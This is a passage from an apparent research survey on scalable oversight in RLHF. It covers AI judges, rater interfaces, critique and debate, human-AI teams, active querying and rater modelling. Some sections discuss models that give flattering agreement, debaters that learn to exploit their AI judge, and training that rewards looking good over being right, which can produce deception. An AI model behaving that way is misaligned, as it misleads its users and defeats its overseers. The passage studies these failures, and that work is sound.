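A principle's effects can be hard to predict from its wording. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a judge with harmless-sounding instructions to emphasize empathy and supportiveness produced a model that agreed inappropriately more often. A badly worded principle also affects more labels than one contractor's misunderstanding, because it applies to all of them and not only to hers. AI judges have their own faults too. In the choice-blindness experiment, some models accepted a false account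 of what they had chosen.

Checking principles should take much less work than labelling every comparison by hand. If a principle gives the wrong result in 1% of comparisons, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. The person checking still has to recognise the mistake, which is easy for a missing drug warning but not for an error in a forty-page treatment plan.

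### Knowing what people value and aiming at it

A model can accurately predict what people value and still be trained toward a different goal. Similarly, a con artist may understand his victim's hopes better than her friends do and use that understanding to take her money.

Wentworth imagines a simulation of every molecule in a person. It could predict everything she says and does, so it must contain her values, but anyone who wanted to use those values as a goal would still have to find them in the simulation. Better prediction makes it more likely that a model contains the right concept, but training determines what the model does with that concept.

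An experiment by Burns and colleagues shows this gap between knowledge and output. On a set of language tasks, they used correct answers to train a linear classifier on a model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time with the original model and 78% after the model had trained on a weak supervisor's labels, which was noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained model's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model, even though the model didn't always give them. This is encouraging about what capable models know, but the researchers needed correct answers to extract that knowledge.

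Assistants sometimes repeat a user's wrong attribution of a poem, even though they can name the right poet when asked. They already know the answer, so more literary knowledge wouldn't fix this. They need training that rewards correcting the user more than agreeing.

The confidence loss doesn't guarantee this either. It reinforces a student's own predictions, which helps if the student is predicting the truth. But a capable model can also confidently predict what its rater will say, and the loss doesn't favour one kind of prediction over the other.

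Wentworth thinks the difference between the two aims would matter even more if models helped to design their successors. A model that aimed at human values would try to pass them on and might improve its understanding of them, while one that aimed at looking good would build a successor that was better at looking good. Developers would find it hard to tell which kind of model they had, because both would give answers that people approved of.

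Developers can't avoid the problem by trying several training methods and keeping the one that seems to work. Wentworth expects deception to be the main way this goes wrong, even if no model intends it, because the developers are selecting whatever looks good to them. To tell whether a method trains a model to give the best answer or the one people would approve of, they need cases where those answers differ and a reliable way to judge which is which.

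## Better ways of asking: interfaces, time and AI assistance

Developers can often get better judgments from the same people by changing how they ask. A rater comparing two answers about ibuprofen might do better with twenty comparisons to finish instead of forty, a "can't tell" button, or the drug's leaflet open beside the answers. These changes wouldn't help her choose between two cancer treatment plans she doesn't understand. She would need help from someone or something that understands them, most likely another AI model, which might have the same faults as the one she is judging.

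### Slips and fatigue

The simplest changes make slips less likely. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024) tests several of them together in a tool called CAL. The tool shows the labeling rules next to the conversation, blocks label combinations that the rules forbid, and offers a series of yes-or-no questions to anyone who is unsure. A "View Previous" button shows an earlier item that the same person gave the same label.

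Ten employees of a technology company labeled conversations between customers and a chatbot, spending 25 minutes with CAL and 25 with a spreadsheet. They reported less mental effort with CAL and completed almost the same number of labels. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and participants rarely used the button for earlier labels. That button could also make labels more consistent without making them better, because someone who misread the rules could consult her earlier labels and repeat the mistake.

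Henley and Piorkowski noticed signs of fatigue after about an hour, which is a reason to try shorter sessions. Raters also seem to improve with practice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, found that unaided crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time in a first round and 82.7% in a later round with the same pool of workers. Some of this rise could come from weaker workers dropping out, but it still suggests bringing the same people back for several short sessions rather than hiring new ones for each batch. Repeating a few items across sessions would show whose judgments had drifted.

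A "can't tell" button keeps raters from guessing when they have no idea, but it can also change the majority. Suppose five of ten raters have never heard that ibuprofen can interact with blood pressure tablets, and they choose the breezy answer A by four to one. The other five half-remember something about kidneys and, if forced to choose, pick the careful answer B by four to one. The labels split evenly. If the second group clicks "can't tell" instead and the developer discards those clicks, A wins by four to one. The developer would do better to keep the clicks and send the question to a pharmacist.

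### Unclear criteria

Clearer criteria can help when raters interpret the same question differently. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000, so it is worth $1 on average. One person buys a ticket and wins, and another keeps her money. Raters asked who behaved better could pick the first person based on results or the second based on judgment.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get raters to use whichever criterion the learner assumes. Judging by results means comparing partial return, the total reward earned during the behaviour shown. Judging by decisions means comparing regret:

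regret = Σ over t of [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)]

V\*(s_t) is the best total reward someone could expect from situation s_t, and Q\*(s_t, a_t) is the best she could expect after taking action a_t there. The lottery winner has a partial return of $998 and a regret of $1, while the person who kept her money has zero for both. If raters prefer the person who kept her money and the learner assumes they are judging by results, it will conclude that the raters dislike winning $998.

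The researchers taught participants the point values in a simple game about driving a delivery vehicle across a grid, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. The kind of guidance participants received varied by group.

| Guidance | People per group | Labels closer to partial return? | Labels closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant total for each route | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
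| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train them, then switch to a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear change |

Showing people the totals requires knowing the true rewards, which RLHF is supposed to discover, so only training people and changing the wording of the question are practical. But people who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue cancelled the benefit of the training.

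The wording changes were small. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for one group and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for another. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to make people consider where the vehicle might end up instead moved them towards judging its decisions. Developers therefore need to test a new wording before relying on it.

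Labels that fit the assumed criterion better didn't always produce a better reward model either. People trained to use partial return followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their labels performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from that kind of comparison. The two criteria largely coincide for single chatbot answers, but they differ for agents that take many steps, such as one that deletes a customer's only backup and never ends up needing it.

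### Long answers

Even with a clear question, a rater has to remember one long answer while she reads the other. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that shows each answer as a list of short claims. GPT-4 splits the answers into claims, and another model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation. The interface shows less relevant claims in lighter grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers.

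With the ibuprofen answers, the rater would see that only B includes the claim about kidneys, which she could easily miss in two blocks of text. But if the relevance model scored that claim low because the question was about a knee, the interface would show the most important warning in pale grey.

In the main study, 160 crowdworkers each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. With DxHF, they chose the correct answer 66.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% without it, and took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain was 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out people who were fully certain of their choices.

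This is encouraging but weak evidence. "Correct" meant matching the existing HH label, so some of the improvement may be closer agreement with an earlier crowdworker's debatable choice. The study also used only ten pairs of answers, so a 47-point change on one pair could produce the whole average gain.

Shi and colleagues removed questions that needed specialist knowledge, and they say the design is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. Putting a claim on its own line also doesn't give raters the knowledge to judge it, such as whether ibuprofen affects the kidneys.

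### Critique and debate

With critique, a model reads an answer and lists its faults, such as a dose in one of the cancer plans that exceeds the published limit. The rater checks each fault and then makes her choice. Developers can train the model by rewarding it for faults that raters confirm. The method depends on faults being easier to check than to find.

False alarms can use up much of the time that an AI critic saves. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark of 91 confirmed errors in published papers. No model found more than 21.1% of them, and at most 6.1% of any model's reports matched a confirmed error. At that rate, a person would have to check about 16 reports to find one confirmed error. Some of the unmatched reports may have identified real errors that nobody had confirmed, and current models probably do better.

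Saunders and colleagues proposed self-critique, a version of this method, in 2022. McAleese and colleagues followed in 2024 with CriticGPT, an OpenAI model. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives the critic an opponent:

1. Two copies of a model each defend a different answer.
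2. They make their arguments, read each other's and reply, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. A judge who knows less than they do picks the more convincing side.
4. If developers use the debate for training, the winning side earns the reward.

Debate between two copies of a model could help a rater if false claims are harder to defend than to expose. She wouldn't need to understand a whole cancer plan if one copy could point her to the line where the other was wrong. This fails if she can't understand that line, or if neither copy can detect the error.

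Experiments often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with the adviser than with a debate. In one of them, the adviser often caused mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence. But this baseline is easy to beat, because a judge who always trusts the adviser will be right only half the time. Real assistants are right much more often, so a debate also needs to be more accurate than simply accepting the assistant's answer.

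### Debates with human judges

The largest recent test is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers in three turns of up to 100 words each.

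People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, where accuracy rose 6.9% with debate and fell 1.3% with a single adviser.

On its own, the gain in the 2026 experiment is only modest evidence that people could tell which side was right, although the debate did change wrong beliefs. The judges started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so becoming unsure and guessing would have produced more than half the gain. The percentages imply that 92 people judged the debates and 53 were right afterwards. If they had all guessed, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. Combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

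Before reading the debates, the AI judges were more accurate than the human judges. GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time before the debates and 90.4% after them. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be chance. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair because the researchers made sure that many of them started with false beliefs but did not plant any in these AI judges. Even so, a developer who wanted labels on these particular claims would have got more accurate ones from GPT-5.2 than from a person who had read a debate.

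### The person, the AI and both together

Three studies let us compare people with the AI that was helping them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, before and after talking to a chatbot. Jain and colleagues had people and an AI model check facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on tasks ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception.

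| Study | People alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3%, or 91.3% when people saw AI-selected evidence |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

In the first study, people would have done better to accept the chatbot's original answers, which were wrong on exactly one of each person's four questions. The researchers had told them that the chatbot was right most of the time. Reading arguments for both answers before the conversation made people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

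Extra time for research didn't solve the problem either. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let participants check long GPT-4 answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

The other two studies combined people and AI by dividing up the work. The AI's answer stood when it was confident, and people usually decided the rest. The benefit of dividing the work this way is:

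gain = share of items people decide × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

In the fact-checking study, people made the decision on 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. Their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI, so overall accuracy rose by 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points. The gain increased to about 3.6 points when people were shown the evidence the AI had found.

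Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 percentage points, or about four of their 952 test items, and their study was far too small to distinguish that from zero. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so routing each item to whichever would get it right would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

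### Over-reliance

The fact-checking study also shows which kind of help leads people to trust the AI too much. Jain and colleagues tested nine displays on the sentences the AI was least confident about. The best display showed only search results and quotations from web pages. When the AI's verdict was right, this display raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the display and 61.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

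Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right. But when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than without help. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing people two opposing explanations, as in a one-round debate, avoided the harm but did not help when the AI was right.

These results didn't last as the raters gained experience. In the later round, when unaided accuracy had reached 82.7%, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were working alone. An interface that suits new raters may need replacing a few months later.

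Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers call this over-reliance. It doesn't meet the stricter standard in the fact-checking study, which requires people to do worse than they would unaided, because the AI's mistakes didn't lower their accuracy.

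The benefits of AI assistance can outweigh the harm from over-reliance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking cases in which a court may rule against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. People using it generally did better than unaided people or the assistant alone. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most.

### Does better AI mean better help?

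One argument for investing in interfaces is that they should become more useful as models improve. A stronger model can find better evidence and notice subtler faults, so the help it gives raters improves as their unaided judgment becomes less reliable.

Experiments by Khan and colleagues in 2024 support this for debate. According to Carro and colleagues, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But Recchia and colleagues report that stronger models did more harm as single advisers, with no opponent. Judges agreed with them more often, even when the models argued for the wrong answer.

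Debate also works less reliably when the debaters can't see any text that is hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly, and a 2026 study in which it helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at identifying correct answers. As models improve, debaters will meet that condition more often when the judge is a human rater, which strengthens the case for debate.

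However, the model being judged also improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Better help may therefore slow the decline in human oversight but not reverse it.

### When the helper has the same faults

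The opposing argument is that AI help moves errors instead of removing them. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in 5% of its medical answers because it has learned something false about drug interactions. A critic model with unrelated flaws might miss a tenth of these mistakes, leaving them in 0.5% of answers, while a copy of the same model might miss nine-tenths, leaving them in 4.5%. The rater would also approve those answers more confidently because the critic had found nothing wrong. The mistakes the critic misses would then be part of the error that all the raters share.

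The best evidence that AI reviewers share habits comes from reviews of scientific papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human review 48.2%, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. But GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were less often correct. AI reviews also overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did. This overlap makes a second AI reviewer less useful than a second independent person of equal skill, though it doesn't prove that the models missed the same things.

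The study also supports the case for AI help, since some scientists said an AI review had raised an important problem that every human reviewer had missed. Other comments show that such help is hard to check. One scientist wrote that an AI criticism "seems reasonable" but admitted to not being an expert in the procedure. A label based on that judgment would mostly record how plausible the criticism sounded.

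AI assistance can also hide the question the rater is supposed to answer. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each task into smaller questions and send people the ones where its confidence was low. On the hard questions they tested, this raised accuracy by 25 points for a reading test and 10 points for factual searches, but did not raise it for spotting deception. For example, the model produced questions about gardening when given a conversation about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI was acting suspiciously.

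Training against an assisted judge could make these gaps worse, because a policy earns reward for errors that both the judge and the helper miss. The evidence so far is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy but taught the debaters to exploit the AI judge. In another, models exploited flawed rewards less after debate training than after ordinary training on AI feedback.

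### What is left for the person to add

Another part of the opposing argument is that people add little once the AI is the better judge. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that supports this. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Teams usually did better than either alone when the person was the better judge, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

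Some earlier successes may also have depended on people knowing things that the model didn't. Suppose a person knows the answer to 20% of questions and accepts the AI's answer to the rest, and the AI is right 75% of the time on both kinds of question. Together they score 80%, five points more than the AI alone. If the AI improves to 95%, they score 96%, and the person adds only one point. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment that had reported optimistic results, they found signs that participants had used this strategy. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly.

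But average accuracy can understate what a person contributes. An AI's rare mistake matters more if it happens consistently in the same kind of case, because a policy can learn to produce such cases. In the deception tasks, people noticed manipulation and everyday signs of fraud that the AI missed, while the AI caught technical threats that people missed. These differences would be valuable in training if developers knew when to ask a person, but they can't tell that from the AI's confidence.

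All three studies in the comparison table also had an answer key, so they measure how well people judge facts. Jain and colleagues point out that when the question is what people themselves prefer, they are by definition more accurate than AI. In the fiancé example, an AI assistant could tell the raters how similar friendships had turned out and leave them to judge how much honesty is worth. If it also recommended an answer, it might change the preference the developer was trying to record.

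## Choosing which questions to ask

The ibuprofen rater may waste much of her morning on comparisons whose outcome the learner could already predict. Developers can avoid some of this waste by letting the learner pick the comparisons, a method called active querying. It works in a loop:

1. Keep several candidate reward models that fit the labels collected so far.
2. Have each candidate predict what raters would choose in many possible comparisons.
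3. Score each comparison by how much its answer would narrow down the candidates.
4. Ask a rater to judge the comparison with the highest score, give more weight to the candidates that predicted her answer, and repeat.

Training many large reward models would take a lot of compute, so researchers often attach several small networks to one language model and treat each network as a candidate reward model.

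### Uncertain questions and informative ones

The simplest score favours comparisons where the predicted chance of choosing either answer is close to 50%. Recent experiments, such as those in *CoAct* (2026), still use this rule as a baseline. However, it does not distinguish cases where the candidates' predictions differ from cases where they all predict that raters will split evenly.

Suppose only two candidates are left, and they are equally likely to be right. One has learned that raters value safety, and the other that they value directness. For the ibuprofen question, the safety candidate predicts that 90% of raters will choose the careful answer, B, and the directness candidate predicts 10%. For two poems about autumn, both predict an even split. The average prediction is 50% for both comparisons, so the simple rule rates them equally. But only a label for the ibuprofen answers would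 help tell the candidates apart.

Expected information gain captures this difference:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each candidate's prediction)

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty about a two-way choice in bits. It equals 1 when each option has a 50% chance and 0 when the outcome is certain. The first term is 1 for both comparisons. The second term is H(0.9), or 0.47, for the ibuprofen answers and 1 for the poems. The ibuprofen label therefore provides 0.53 bits of information on average, and the poem label provides none. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes this approach as looking for the question on which the candidates disagree most.

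Rater errors sharply reduce the information gain. If 30% of labels flip at random, the candidates' predictions for B move to 66% and 34%, and the ibuprofen label provides only 0.08 bits. About seven such labels would supply as much information as one reliable label.

To compare this loss with the benefit of choosing questions, suppose one comparison in five is as informative as the ibuprofen one and the rest are like the poems. The table gives the average information gain per label, in bits.

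| | No flips | 30% of labels flip |
|---|---|---|
| Random comparisons | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Best comparisons | 0.53 | 0.08 |

Choosing the comparisons multiplies the gain by five, while eliminating the flips multiplies it by seven, so a careful rater given random comparisons would provide more information than an error-prone rater given the best ones. The error-prone rater would provide more if fewer than one comparison in seven were informative.

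### Easy questions

The second term of the formula also favours questions that raters find easy. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) interpret the first term as a robot's uncertainty about a person's answer and the second as the person's own uncertainty about it. The best question has a high first term and a low second term.

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate, with possible speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second. Under a rule meant to eliminate half of the possibilities, the robot would ask whether a person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but the person couldn't see the difference. They prove that a popular rule of this kind, called volume removal, gives its highest possible score to a question that shows the same movement twice, whereas information gain gives that question a score of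 zero.

One study compared two rules for choosing questions, information gain and volume removal, with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people using a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule. People found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from their answers to those questions. But the study had no group that answered random questions. In separate tests with simulated users, information gain produced far fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than random questions.

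Adding an "About Equal" option reduced wrong answers further. Bıyık and colleagues also derived a rule to stop asking questions when the cost of every remaining question exceeds its information gain. A developer could use this rule to stop paying for labels when more of them would not justify the raters' time.

A question is easy in this sense if a person with known values would answer it consistently, but she could still be consistently wrong. The ibuprofen question seems easy to a contractor who has never heard of the drug interaction. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how accurately it models the person.

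### Choosing who answers

A learner can also choose whom to ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) imagines a system that recommends conferences to a PhD student. The system can ask three professors which kinds of paper are most relevant to her. One professor answers at random, one is barely better than chance, and one is almost always right. Each day, the system can recommend a conference or ask a professor, but not both.

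The most reliable professor isn't always the best one to ask. Suppose application papers are worth either 8 or 6 to the student, and benchmark papers are worth 5. The student is choosing between a conference with mostly application papers and one with mostly benchmark papers, and the better choice depends on which value is right. The reliable professor prefers application papers in both cases, so the student can't learn the size of the gap from her answer. A less reliable professor might prefer them 82% of the time if they are worth 8 but only 62% of the time if they are worth 6. The less reliable professor's mistakes are informative because she makes more of them when the options are close in value.

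This advantage can be too small to use. With the error rate that Freedman and colleagues give their second professor, she would prefer application papers 50.7% of the time in the first case and 50.2% in the second. Telling the two cases apart would take about 40,000 answers.

In simulations of 20 such problems, a system that chose which professor to ask recommended better conferences than one that was assigned a professor at random. This is unsurprising, because two of the three professors gave almost useless answers. The method also assumes that the professors all share the same values, so it wouldn't apply to the raters who disagreed about the friend's fiancé.

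A rater's reliability also varies by topic. A pharmacist is a good person to ask about ibuprofen but may be no better than anyone else at judging poems. Liu and colleagues point out in their statistical survey that many methods assume a rater is equally expert on every topic. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) drops this assumption and chooses the comparison and the rater together. It reports better results than choosing only one of them or choosing both at random.

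Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, describes a system that ranks annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue before assigning each item. It reduced labeling errors and, to a lesser extent, improved the accuracy of the trained models. However, the annotators were simulated, and the simulation assumed that fatigue lowered their performance by 2% or 4%. The tasks were classification problems, such as recognising digits, rather than preference comparisons. The results show that scheduling by fatigue can help if developers know how tired annotators are and how much fatigue affects them.

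### How many labels selection saves

Early attempts to use information gain with language models were disappointing. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) cite one by Gleave and Irving that found no benefit over random choice, and they attribute this partly to redundant questions. Developers usually send raters comparisons in large batches, and a learner that fills a batch with the top-scoring comparisons may choose many that are nearly the same.

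In the ibuprofen example, the first label provides 0.53 bits of information and leaves one candidate with a 90% probability. A second label for the same pair then provides only 0.21 bits, although both labels looked equally valuable before anyone had answered. Melo and colleagues reduce this redundancy by adding a bonus for requests unlike those already in the dataset. Their method needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection on one dataset of human preferences between summaries and 68% fewer on another.

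Later results vary widely, partly because the experiments compare different things.

| Experiment | Source of labels | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues, reward model | People | Random choice | 33% and 68% fewer labels |
| Melikidze and colleagues, policy | Language model | Random choice | 5,000 to 10,000 labels beat 60,000 |
| Melikidze and colleagues, reward model | Language model | Full dataset without active selection | About 40,000 labels match the full dataset |
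| Asghari and colleagues, policy | Simulated rater | Ordinary RLHF | Under 20,000 labels match 200,000 |
| Oh and colleagues, policy | Language and reward models | Random choice | No consistent saving |

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to each request from 30 language models and tested several ways of choosing two for comparison. The two best new methods chose pairs where one answer was probably much better than the other, and they improved the policy's average benchmark score by 0.120 and 0.127. Choosing pairs at random improved the score by 0.046, while choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome improved it by only 0.016.

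Pairing a clearly better answer with a clearly worse one gives the policy a strong example to learn from, even when it was obvious which one raters would choose. One method used no labels and treated every answer from a model with 32 billion parameters as better than one from a model with 0.6 billion. It improved the policy's score by 0.137, the most of any method. But a reward model trained on those pairs improved much less than one trained on random pairs. These benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how much a method reveals about people's preferences.

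*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a tenfold reduction in the labels needed, but this can't be attributed to the choice of questions alone. Besides choosing informative pairs, its algorithm updates the reward model and policy after every batch and uses a modified training rule that keeps performance from collapsing. The baseline collects all its labels from the starting policy before training. The paper also extrapolates to a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, and puts the reductions in earlier studies at two- to fivefold.

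Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters and compared random pairs of answers with pairs chosen in two steps. The learner first picked the requests where its own answers varied most, then the pairs where it predicted the largest difference in quality. Choosing pairs this way did not consistently increase how often judges preferred the trained model to its starting point. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, one model won 85% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 66% after training on chosen ones.

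Selecting pairs prevented some large drops in performance. With random pairs, one 2-billion-parameter model lost an average of about 10 or 12 percentage points on general benchmarks, depending on the reward model, but it lost almost nothing with selected pairs. The losses varied greatly between runs, and each condition had only three runs. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

Oh and colleagues argue that the benefit is too small to justify making each training cycle about 20 times slower. Their argument is convincing when an AI judge supplies the labels, but less so when people do. The extra time was about three minutes on one GPU per cycle, which could easily be worthwhile if it saved a few judgments by a doctor. The study also tested only one selection rule, which doesn't calculate information gain. Zhao and Jun (2026) report in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference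 Learning* that rules designed specifically for preference data need fewer labels than existing ones.

### What a capable learner still needs to ask

Oh and colleagues suggest that selection did so little because their models already knew most of what they needed. This fits the optimistic view of capable learners. If a model needs few labels, choosing them well can save only a few. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely standards takes about 10 bits, or at least 19 labels at 0.53 bits each. If prior knowledge has narrowed the choice to two, it takes one bit, or at least two labels.

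The standards that remain may agree about almost everything. Suppose two of them differ on only 1% of comparisons. A developer who picks comparisons at random will need 100 on average to find one that separates them, while a learner that can predict which answer each standard recommends can choose one directly. For example, "protect the user's health" and "protect the user's health unless she has clearly accepted the risk" recommend the same answer to most medical questions. They differ for a climber who knows the dangers and wants advice on a risky route.

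The null result doesn't rule this out, because Oh and colleagues measured average win rates on ordinary requests, where a change affecting 1% of answers would be hard to detect. Testing the idea would require reliable judgments on a set of rare cases where plausible standards conflict.

Information gain alone wouldn't identify the most important of these questions. A comparison that settles whether raters prefer sonnets to limericks can score as highly as one that settles when to override a user's wishes. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes the related point that a question can reveal a lot about a model's parameters without improving the predictions that matter. It proposes measuring information about those predictions instead, which requires someone to specify the relevant cases. For a policy, those cases should include the unusual answers it might learn to give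 during training, as well as the answers raters have already seen.

### When the chosen questions get wrong answers

Choosing questions changes which comparisons raters see but not how they judge them. If every rater adds the same bonus for confident answers, the labels will include that bonus however the questions are chosen. Choosing informative questions can even make the model learn this bias sooner.

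In the example with two candidates, one for safety and one for directness, suppose that raters value safety on reflection, but only 38% of them choose B because A sounds confident. Each vote for B multiplies the odds of the safety candidate by nine, and each vote for A divides them by nine. After 20 labels for comparisons like this, the odds would typically be about 38,000 to one in favour of directness. Information gain measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. By this measure, the labels would be a success, because the learner's uncertainty would have almost disappeared. But the measure assumes that the candidates include an accurate account of how people answer.

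The danger is greater for a capable learner that is deciding between human values and a model of its raters. In the earlier example, the two differed on 1% of comparisons, and the rater model caught up after about 800 random comparisons. If the learner asked only about comparisons on which the two differ, the rater model would catch up after about eight. Those questions would be well chosen, but ordinary raters would be the wrong people to answer them.

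Selection can also favor the questions that raters are least able to judge. A learner that is already good at judging everyday advice will be most uncertain about difficult cases, such as the two cancer plans, where raters may only be able to guess. If the learner modeled their answers as guesses, it would expect no information from them and wouldn't select these questions. If it modeled the raters as being as reliable as usual, it would keep selecting these questions and treat the guesses as evidence. With predictions of 90% and 10%, nine coin-flip answers would always lead it to assign at least 90% probability to one candidate, and about half the time more than 99.8%. In Wu's experiment, flipping the labels on hard pairs did far more damage than flipping those on easy ones, which suggests that such errors could be quite harmful.

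The experiments on saving labels provide little evidence about this risk. Melo and colleagues tested their reward models on additional human labels, and Asghari and colleagues used the same simulated rater for training and testing. A bias shared by the training and test labels would count as correct in both. Melikidze and colleagues warn that their method may amplify biases in annotators or AI judges.

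Selection may therefore be most useful for deciding which comparisons should get an expert, more time or several independent opinions. Li and Cai's result supports this, because a learner needs some clean labels to determine how far to trust its other sources. If a pharmacist rather than a hurried contractor answered the eight questions that separate human values from the rater model, the same efficient selection would steer the learner towards human values.

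Developers should still set aside some labels for random comparisons. If all of a learner's candidate models predict that daily ibuprofen is safe for everyone, the learner won't select a comparison that tests this. A random sample can include one, but the label will help only if the labeler knows about the drug interaction that makes daily ibuprofen unsafe for some people.

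## Modelling the rater: what can be recovered and what cannot

Choosing better questions doesn't change how raters answer them, but a learner with an accurate model of its raters' errors could correct their answers. In the earlier example, the careful ibuprofen answer, B, was truly better by 1.0 point, but the other answer got a 1.5-point bonus for sounding confident, so B scored 0.5 lower. Subtracting the bonus would restore B's 1.0-point lead.

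To separate a rater's values from her biases, the learner needs a rater model, an explicit account of how her values, knowledge and biases produce her labels. The learner can't infer this model from the labels alone, because a rater who sincerely values confident prose would make the same choices as one who is biased towards it.

### Values and mistakes that look the same

In 2015 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, simplified this difficulty into what he called the easy goal inference problem. In this problem, we have a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of experiences, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The task is to work out, even roughly, what she wants. Christiano thought nobody knew how to do this, even though the table removes every practical obstacle to learning about her.

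The table already predicts her choices perfectly, so better prediction doesn't help. An AI system that copied the table would make all her choices, including the bad ones. To do better than her, the system needs a way to identify which of her choices to discard. Christiano expected a full description of human error to be about as hard to write as a full description of human behaviour. He accepted that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving across town, where people act almost rationally, but he doubted they would work for designing a city.

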